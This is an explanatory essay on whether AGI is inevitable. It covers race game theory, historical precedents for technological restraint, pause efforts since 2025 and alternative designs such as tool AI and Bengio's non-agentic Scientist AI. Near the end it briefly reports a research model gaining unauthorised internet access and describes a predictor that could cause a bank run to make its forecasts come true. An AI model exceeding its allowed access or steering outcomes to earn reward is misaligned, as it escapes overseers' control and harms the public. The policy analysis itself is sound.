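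The order in which technologies arrive matters because one can protect people from another. Drago points out that nobody has to invent better cyberattacks before inventing better cyberdefences. Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up the safer or more useful technology relative to the riskier one. If hospitals get AI that repairs their software two years before criminals get AI that breaks into it, both technologies still get invented, but fewer hospitals lose their records.

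Cleaning rooms is a poor example of a job that needs AGI, because a cleaning robot doesn't have to write contracts or do chemistry. Specialised machines could in principle automate a thousand kinds of job without any general system. Mechanize's argument also depends on the premise that one general system is cheaper than all the specialised ones. That may well be true, but it depends on costs and isn't a law of history. Drago disputes the economics for a different reason. He expects people to pay for AI that keeps them employable, and thinks its makers could improve it faster because they would have more customers to learn from.

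The claim that AGI must come now has the least support, and Barnett and colleagues don't really make it. Their essay on the inevitability of automation ends with a job advertisement, which Drago finds odd. The advertisement is consistent with the essay, because they think people can still choose to hasten automation. But if new staff can bring full automation forward, the same people could delay it by working on something else. A 20-year delay would matter a great deal to people who need one of the promised cures or a job.

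### Determinists who reject the conclusion

*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", who thinks the way a society produces things largely explains how it is governed. Rice farmers need shared irrigation, for instance, while wheat suits family farms, so the two crops favour different kinds of society. The writer therefore worries about AI, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well.

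The essay compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose its colonies, because a small country couldn't afford to run such a distant empire forever. Yet Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also responds to Mechanize's stream metaphor, noting that much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, including ice that has stayed frozen for over a million years.

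*Water Above the Ocean* does not oppose AI. It rejects a unilateral halt by the United States and favors getting self-driving cars soon, because they could save millions of lives. It objects that Barnett and colleagues present a decision to go faster as inevitable. It accepts that going faster may be worth giving society less time to prepare, but says they have to argue for it.

In *Human Agency at Stake*, the LessWrong contributor senyakk accepts even more of Mechanize's premises. Senyakk expects autonomous machines to come unless there is a worldwide catastrophe, but considers it still open who will own them and who will benefit. In senyakk's view, the answers will decide how much control people have over their lives.

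In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the idea that AGI is inevitable. Kulveit agrees that humanity currently coordinates poorly, but argues that it could improve and then choose which technologies to develop. If so, past failures to control technologies would be a poor guide to the future, because people might have stronger institutions by then. How much coordination would have to improve depends on the incentives of the developers who would have to stop.

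### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. The numbers here are invented. If neither builds, each keeps a business worth 60. If both build, each gets 70. If only one builds, it gets 100 and the other is left with 10. But building might cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and the risk is the same whether one builds or both do. The table shows what A can expect on average at two levels of risk.

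| Risk of disaster | A's choice | If B holds back | If B builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back | 60 | 8 |
| 20% | Build | 80 | 56 |
| 50% | Hold back | 60 | 5 |
| 50% | Build | 50 | 35 |

At a risk of 20%, A does better by building, whether or not B does. B is in the same position, so both build and expect 56 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people mean when they say that nobody can risk stopping.

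At a 50% risk of disaster, A should build only if B does. If B builds, A gains no safety by holding back, since B's disaster would ruin A too. But if B holds back, A is better off holding back too, because a 50% chance of 100 is worth less than a certain 60. Both now want to stop, but they don't trust each other to do it. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to hold back.

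The first situation becomes the second at a risk of 40%. New evidence about the danger is enough to move a developer across that threshold, even if the technology and the prize stay the same. Below a risk of about 14%, there is no dilemma, because both developers gain by building.

Verification helps at either level of risk, but in different ways. At 50%, good evidence that B is holding back is enough for A to hold back too. At 20%, A would build despite that evidence, because it expects 80 from building alone. But if B could detect A's project early enough to catch up, A would expect only 56, less than the 60 it gets by keeping the agreement. A penalty of more than 20 for cheating would also deter A.

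The outlook is worse if the developers disagree about the risk, because the less worried one can lead the other to build. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 50%, A builds regardless, and B builds too because it expects A to.

### What richer models add

Real developers keep advancing and could stop at any point, rather than making a single decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms and assume that a firm that stops can't start again. Each step a firm takes raises its profits by some percentage and adds some chance of permanent ruin for both firms. Roughly, if another month of progress would add 3% to profits and a 2% chance of ruin, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If it would add 2% to profits and a 3% chance of ruin, the firm prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

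If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the two percentages meet. If detection is too slow, or each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational, it can be rational for both to keep going until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to delay stopping until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Even the best outcome in the model may be too risky for everyone else, because the firms weigh the chance of ruin only against their own profits.

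Some leaders of AI companies talk as if a lack of trust were already the obstacle to a pause. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. An executive risks little by favouring a pause he doesn't expect to happen. Still, executives aren't the only ones who want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

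Other models disagree about how much room there is for restraint:

- *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which players develop AI safely or unsafely. If they must pick one policy and stick to it, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and safe development is the only one above about 92%. Between those figures, either can be stable. But a disaster in this game costs only the unsafe player, so a player can escape the danger by being careful alone. With AGI, that might not be possible.
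- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which fear of coming second makes rivals race even though each expects to lose by it. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because they leave the payoffs as they were. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma. Where both sides already want to stop, a promise can be enough if they believe it.

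Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about states. In their model, two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Whether pausing is in a state's own interest depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both should race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each should pause even if the other races. Between the thresholds, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

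Most people would surely say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that accepted both the model and the 15% figure should therefore pause even without an agreement. Since governments haven't done so, they presumably think the risk is much lower, or give a catastrophe less weight than the model allows. Two of the seven researchers also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, "pausing" means taking the greatest possible care, and one of the states still wins the race to superintelligence afterward. Even if the model is right, it supports building superintelligence later and more safely rather than never building it.

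The gain from winning a race to AGI matters as much as the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies the assumptions behind the view that a country should race, including that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage. The first assumption looks more plausible than it did in 2025, but the second is less certain because rivals have been matching one another's models within months. A three-month lead could still be decisive if the leader's AI improved itself very quickly. Otherwise, the company or country in second place would lose much less than the race models usually assume.

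### When a belief in inevitability causes a race

In the hypothetical race with a 50% risk, A holds back if it is confident that B will too, but builds if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to build. Persuading A that AGI is inevitable can therefore start a race between two developers who would both have preferred to stop.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this mechanism to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge claimed that accelerating technology would inevitably lead to a "singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini agree that those who think AGI is inevitable face immense pressure to be first. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable,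 it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Altman argued for founding OpenAI by saying that AI was coming anyway and should not be left to Google. Founding it added another competitor, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to start a third, Anthropic. Each new company gave the others more reason to think that somebody would build AGI.

Fisher and Severini also think that believers in a transformative AGI have a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that machine intelligence is feasible and that technology will keep accelerating. The results of 2026 have lightened that burden without weakening the point about competition, which applies most strongly when AGI looks feasible. But belief alone isn't enough to produce AGI, since many researchers in the 1960s were sure that human-level machines were coming and didn't build any.

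A prediction is still correct if it comes true because people believed it, so the belief that AGI is coming is one more reason to expect it. But whether the cause is physics or expectations matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the outcome. For example, when depositors expect a run on their bank, each of them is right to withdraw, and a sound bank can fail. Governments made bank runs much rarer by insuring deposits, so savers no longer had to guess what others would do.

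For AI developers, the equivalent would be a reliable way to check one another's training runs, with a penalty for cheating that outweighed the gain. Checking is easier while training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. If Bostrom is right that general progress eventually makes a neglected technology easy to develop, checking will get harder as chips and methods improve.

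## Have societies turned away from useful technologies before?

People who think the world could decline to build AGI often cite human cloning or nuclear power, while those who think it couldn't cite the atomic bomb. All three are real precedents, but they support different conclusions, so the details of each case matter.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague feared these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in laboratories and in human intestines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg held off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter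 asking other scientists to hold off too.

The letter asked for less than people now tend to remember. According to *Trust in Science*, it covered two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Everyone complied, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, over some loud objections, that the work should resume under strict rules.

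The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued its rules in July 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies without NIH funding followed the rules voluntarily. Congress never passed a law, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated its laboratories. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that the biotechnology company Biogen built a pilot plant there because the rules were clear and consistent. Harvard and MIT are also nearby, so this is weak evidence that regulation attracts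 investment, but the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Some critics had wanted a lasting ban. According to Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), one of them, the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri, suggested that the Nobel Committee promise never to give a prize in the field, though Berg won one in 1980. If Cavalieri had prevailed, people with diabetes would have waited longer for genetically engineered insulin, and might never have got it. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing research until the evidence comes in, but not for giving up a technology.

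Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes. In 1974 the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before opposing camps had become entrenched, whereas later controversies involved economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the Future of Life Institute for borrowing the approach for AI, starting with an invitation-only conference that produced a set of principles. In March 2023 the institute also published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies carried on.

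### Human cloning

In 1996 researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose nucleus had been removed. It took them 277 tries. President Clinton halted federal funding for human cloning, and many countries banned it, but forecasters did not expect such measures to hold. Scientific American's *I, Clone* predicted that a team would probably announce the first cloned baby in the first five years of the new century, and that there would be hundreds or thousands a few years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had "no doubt" that human cloning would happen soon and called the ethical barriers feeble (Kurzweil (2001), in *Human Cloning is the Least of It*).

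WIRED magazine was the most insistent. Dave Karpf went back through its old issues and found that between 1997 and 2002 it repeatedly argued that human cloning was coming and that people should get used to it. In 1998 it quoted Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone a person, as saying, "If I don't do it, someone else will." On its February 2001 cover, it said that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, which claimed a cloning patent, told the magazine that somebody had surely done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down. A quarter of a century after that cover, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

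Karpf thinks WIRED went wrong about human cloning by imagining science as the work of lone geniuses who break the rules. A real attempt would require a team to deceive its university's review board, and every member would be risking a career on an experiment that would probably fail. Private investors would be little help, since they accept known risks but rarely fund basic research with unpredictable results. He also argues that talk of inevitability changed the question from "if" to "when", so nobody had to explain why cloning people was worth doing. He now sees the same shift in Sam Altman's predictions about AGI.

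The bans don't fully explain why humans haven't been cloned, though, because cloning is also hard. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give live-birth rates of 1% to 3% for most mammals in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*. When they tried a standard method on rhesus monkeys, they transferred 484 embryos into 96 surrogate mothers and got one live birth, and that infant died within a day. A new technique, which gave the embryos healthy placenta-forming cells, then produced one healthy male. Barnett and colleagues write that human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, but that is true only for someone prepared to accept a great many failed pregnancies. Perhaps the methods would be better by now if the bans hadn't stopped researchers from practising on people.

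International law contributed little to preventing human cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty in 2001. Governments agreed that cloning babies should be banned but disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 they passed an ambiguous, non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. National laws and a general lack of demand were enough to prevent human cloning without a treaty.

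### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on has turned out to be easier than cloning. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that babies had been born from embryos in which he had altered a gene to protect them from their father's HIV. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the condemnation that followed at home and abroad, and a call by leading scientists for a moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to cover cloning human embryos and unethical gene editing, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*.

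One small team had been enough to break the norm, which is now under more pressure. Tangermann reported in June 2026 that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage (*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The New York start-up Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits of editing out diseases outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Another start-up, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Altman, according to *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

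Restraint still has some effect. Two of Preventive's rivals closed within a year, one because it ran out of money and the other because its founders fell out. Many countries prohibit the use of edited embryos for pregnancy, which deters investors. But the founder of one of the failed companies expected the first customers to travel to places with looser IVF rules. Supporters also think editing could eventually cost about $5,000 per embryo, compared with $2 million or more for some gene therapies. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley who thinks the real aim is often to make "improved" babies, believes with regret that nobody can stop these companies. He may be right, although people were at least as confident that nobody could stop cloning. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes the global rules as fragmented and largely voluntary.

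### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a useful technology that some societies cut back. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because of public opposition and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and partly because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and the United States nearly a fifth. Each country made its own decision, and several are now reconsidering.

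Barnett and colleagues think this proves little, because a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else could match them and many countries therefore built them. The United States tested its first in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. But the weapons then spread less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, yet only nine have it today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. A treaty, inspections and American promises to defend allies all helped limit the spread, as did the difficulty of making the fuel, which takes large plants that are hard to hide.

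Governments failed to prevent the atomic bomb but then did quite well at limiting its spread. That is only partly encouraging about AGI, because the claim that AGI will arrive requires only that someone build it. Limiting its spread would help a great deal if the main danger is that many people might misuse it, but would come too late if the danger is that the first system escapes control.

Mechanize leaves out biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that the treaty banning them has 188 member states, and that no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect in 1975. However, the treaty has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. The ban was also easier for nuclear powers to accept because they already had a more dependable deterrent.

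### Renewable energy

The cases so far were all attempts to stop or slow a technology. In energy, by contrast, governments and investors paid for a cleaner alternative before it could compete. Drago, in his reply to Mechanize, calls this one of history's most profound examples of differential technological development.

Solar panels show how this works. Their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, as manufacturers have learned to make them better. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of what it did at the start (0.8^10). But the first buyers pay the high early prices while later buyers get the benefit, so a private buyer has little reason to go first. Space programmes bought early panels because satellites had few other sources of power. From 2000 Germany guaranteed generous payments for solar electricity, and Chinese factories later greatly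 expanded production. Solar is now among the cheapest ways to generate electricity in much of the world. Karpf says that once governments had made renewables a priority, progress was faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

Renewable energy produces about a third of the world's electricity. Drago's figure of close to half is nearer its share of generating *capacity*. The world still burns roughly as much coal as it ever has. Subsidies created a competitor to fossil fuels within a few decades, but they haven't got rid of fossil fuels.

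Doing the same for AI would mean funding tools that keep people in work, or defences against AI-enabled attacks, before the market would pay for them. Drago thinks talent is the scarcest input. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which suggests that a small number of people could shift the field's direction by working on something else. He also thinks time is short, because ordinary people can pay for tools that assist them only while they still have jobs. AI may not leave decades between the first warnings and the worst damage, as climate change did.

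Another difficulty is knowing which technology is safer. Solar panels obviously emit less carbon than coal plants, but the safer choice is harder to identify in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which helped start the present race.

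### What made restraint work

The table compares the cases in which people tried to hold something back. The entries are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Technology | Good substitute? | Military value | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Moral revulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Uncertain | Many laboratories, mostly with one funder | Low | Some | Brief pause, then rules |
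| Human cloning | Yes, other fertility treatment | None | Few specialist teams | Low before a birth | Strong | Ban has held |
| Heritable gene editing | Often, embryo screening | None for decades | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Strong, especially for enhancement | One known breach, growing pressure |
| Nuclear power | Yes, other fuels | Indirect | Dozens of states | High | Mixed | Cut back in some countries |
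| Nuclear weapons | No | Decisive | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Strong, after their first use | Built, but spread limited |
| Biological weapons | Partly, nuclear weapons | High but unreliable | Many states | Very low | Strong | Secret violations, no known attack by a state on another |

Restraint lasted longest where people gave up little. Someone who can't clone a child can usually have one another way, and cloning has no military use. Moral revulsion seems to help mostly in such cases. Horror at Hiroshima didn't stop the Soviet bomb, though it may have helped to stop later ones. Ease of detection matters most when a state has a strong reason to cheat. But six cases are too few to separate these influences. Cloning is repellent to most people, difficult and militarily useless, so nobody can say which of the three did the most to prevent it.

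These cases support much of Mechanize's objection, since none shows the whole world giving up a technology that offered a quick, overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues add three cases in which governments failed to control a technology. Catholic monarchies censored printing, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

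All three, however, were attempts to contain something that already existed and was fairly cheap to copy. They are a good guide to what would happen after someone published a finished AGI that ran on ordinary computers, but a weaker guide to whether a few companies could agree not to spend billions of dollars creating it. If the only fair test is a technology with a decisive advantage and no substitute, the sample is too small to establish a law of history. It consists mainly of the atomic bomb, which the United States built during a world war for fear that Germany would get it first.

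Renewable energy is the best answer to the objection, because it shows that people can create a substitute. Mechanize treats the availability of alternatives as a property of the technology, but it also depends on which alternatives people have paid to develop. Coal was much harder to give up in 1975, when renewable energy was less developed, than it is now.

### How frontier AI compares

AGI has possible substitutes for most particular purposes. A hospital that wants better diagnoses could use a specialised system, much as a country without reactors can use gas. But a company that wants one machine to do any job has, by definition, no substitute for AGI, which in that respect resembles the nuclear bomb. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and develop AI as a human tool. The plan depends partly on how many of AGI's benefits such tools could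 deliver.

AI differs most from cloning in its military value. Governments expect AI to matter in intelligence, cyberattack and war, so a state that stopped developing it alone would worry about those that continued. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison because the bomb's power was clear from the first test, whereas nobody knows how large an advantage the first AGI would give its owner, or whether the owner could control it.

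**Number of capable actors.** Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, so in this respect AI looks more like nuclear weapons than gene editing. But that number may not stay small, because a stolen or published model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied as easily as encryption software.

Unlike He Jiankui's laboratory, a data centre with 100,000 specialised chips is expensive and easy to find. An inspector could count the chips without access to the company's research, but would find it much harder to tell what they are doing, since the same building can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. In that way AI resembles biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

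Few people feel the moral revulsion toward AGI that they feel toward cloning babies. Many use AI every day and like it, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey only 17% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. Superintelligence worries people more, but most of that worry is about safety, and a company can promise to make a machine safe more easily than it can persuade people that cloning is decent.

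Restraint is also easier before an industry has formed. Berg and his colleagues paused before anyone had built an industry on recombinant DNA, so they gave up some months of research and very little money. AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars and have shareholders, customers and allies in government. On most of these conditions, AGI is harder to hold back than any technology the world has held back before. The main exception is that AGI depends on scarce and conspicuous hardware, though that dependence may not last as methods improve.

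### Attempts at restraint since 2025

The broadest appeal so far is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its tens of thousands of signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern neural networks. The statement has no legal force. It also does not cover AGI, so a company could comply with it while building a machine that matches people at everything.

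In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), and a definition broad enough to catch dangerous systems early does risk catching ordinary ones too. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban might be easier to define, but it would still be hard to enforce because companies already use AI to write much of their code.

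The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal has no signatories so far. Even if every G20 member signed it, they could still build AGI, provided that people stayed in charge. The proposal is therefore more relevant to the form claim, that powerful AI must be autonomous, than to the arrival claim.

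OpenAI is the only developer in this list that stopped anything. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses have ended. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

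These pauses disprove the crudest version of inevitability, in which competition is too fierce for any company to stop even for a week. OpenAI stopped, fixed something and remained among the leaders. The pauses also show that stopping is technically simple, at least for a company that wants to do it. But OpenAI risked little of its lead, because it stopped for only 11 days and competitors took three months to catch up with Astra. It chose when to stop and when to restart, and its stated aim did not change. The closest precedent is Asilomar, where scientists paused in order to continue more safely. No pause so far has shown whether a company would give up AGI, or even wait a year for it while a rival moved ahead.

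## What else could AI research aim for?

A company that gave up AGI would need something else for its thousands of engineers to build. Defenders of AGI complain that its critics have nothing to suggest. In *AGI*, for example, Rowson (2026) calls AGI the wrong priority because, with the possible exception of medicine, it is unclear which of the world's major problems come from a lack of general intelligence. He attributes many of them to greed and warmongering, writing that "the problem with Satan is not that he has a low IQ", but he doesn't propose anything for AI researchers to build instead.

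Other critics have proposed detailed alternatives. These also test the form claim, that powerful AI must be a general, autonomous substitute for people. That claim is false if researchers can leave out generality or autonomy and keep most of the benefits.

### Tools that lack one ingredient

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to build AI tools instead of AGI. The executive summary of his essay *Keep The Future Human* defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI can have one of these properties or, with more care, two, but never all three at the level of the best people. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo is extremely capable but can only play Go, and a bot that bids in online auctions acts by itself but can do nothing else.

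Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes many systems that researchers could still build, including narrow systems with superhuman skill, "oracles" that answer questions on any subject without acting, and general systems no better than people. Engineers could also combine components into a larger system, as long as people could understand how the components worked together. Any system that acted by itself would need a guarantee, meaning a figure for how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe the figure. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Researchers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre expects AI to extend the method to long ones. AI's recent success with computer-checked proofs makes this more plausible, but somebody still has to define mathematically what it means for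 a machine to be under control.

Aguirre admits that curing diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a mistake could be permanent. The exceptions are the people who would die before then, and there would be more of them the longer the wait lasted.

The three properties are also technically hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A programmer can do it with a short loop of ordinary code that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Aguirre suggests training models that plan badly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the tool less useful,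 since people often want such advice. Otherwise the limit has to come from rules about how people use the model, which Aguirre would back with caps on computing power and stricter liability.

The plan has also become harder to follow. In 2025 Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time. GPT-6 Astra is well beyond those systems. It is general and can work by itself, although it is only moderately reliable at office work, so it is debatable whether it combines all three properties at a high enough level. Following the plan now might require companies to withdraw abilities that customers already pay for, which is harder than not developing them.

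### Many specialists in place of one machine

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way of doing without AGI in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Each service does one kind of task with limited time and resources. If a city wants a bridge, one service might propose designs, another estimate their costs and a third look for ways they could collapse, while engineers choose between them. When people need a new ability, a service that develops other services supplies it. So together, the services could eventually do everything an AGI could do, and could speed up AI research itself, without any single machine pursuing long-term goals.

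The drawbacks come from having to coordinate the services. Somebody has to divide the work, and a design service may lack a flood-forecasting service's results. Aguirre, who cites Drexler's model with approval, accepts that such systems might take more engineering effort than one very large neural network. A customer could also assemble the services into an agent. Drexler didn't claim that this was impossible, only that people wouldn't need to do it. Companies have since given AI systems many separate, limited jobs, as in Drexler's model, but they usually use one general model for all of them.

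Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, also want to replace that model. They propose "domain-specific superintelligence", which would be superhuman in one field and need no knowledge of others. To build it, researchers would first write down the field's concepts explicitly, for example in a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relations between them. A medical graph might record that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down drug B. Software can follow these two links to generate a question about what happens to a patient who takes both drugs. Researchers would then train a small language model on thousands of such questions, with answers that follow from the graph.

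A general but lightweight model would then route questions to these specialists. Asked to evaluate a new medicine, it would send the legal questions to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, then combine the answers. Belova and colleagues expect this system to use orders of magnitude less energy than a giant model, because only the specialists a question needs would run. They also expect some of the specialists to fit on a phone. An organisation could also replace one specialist without retraining the rest.

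This design depends on somebody writing the graph. That is feasible for drug interactions, but much harder for negotiating a divorce or managing a school, where experts can't easily state what they know. The receptionist also has to understand a question well enough to divide it, and often nobody knows how to divide the hardest questions.

Belova and colleagues argue that a society of specialists would make AGI as a single giant model "redundant", but they expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as people add specialists. A successful society would presumably count as AGI under a definition based on what a system can do, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Belova and colleagues therefore reject one way of building AGI more clearly than they reject AGI as a goal.

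### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build AI without agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have copied both intelligence and agency from people, when they could have copied intelligence alone. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

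Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design, which works in three stages:

1. **Sort the data.** An ordinary language model that reads "the Earth is flat" learns to produce such sentences. Scientist AI would record that a certain person wrote the sentence on a certain date, and would treat the flatness of the Earth as a separate hypothesis that may be false.
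2. **Predict.** A neural network learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given the evidence. It can answer at once, or first consider intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and judge how likely each one is.
3. **Check before release.** Ordinary software asks the predictor how much an answer or action would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

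The most important rule is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its forecasts come true, and a bank regulator uses it. The system could score well by forecasting a bank run, because the forecast would frighten depositors into starting one. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor only to explain a fixed set of past data, so causing a bank run would not increase its reward.

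They then try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The kind of danger they consider needs many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the separate steps of an attack to be safe. They argue that very few predictors would make such a pattern of errors, even among predictors that fit the data equally well. Their bound is

$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor} \le C \times R,$$

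where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The inequality is reassuring only if both numbers in it are small, and the argument that they are small relies on assumptions about training. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, but they acknowledge that a dangerous pattern might coincide with something training does favour. They specify what the data-sorting stage must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. That stage may be the hardest part, since it involves sorting most of what people have ever written. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that other people build on top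 of the predictor.

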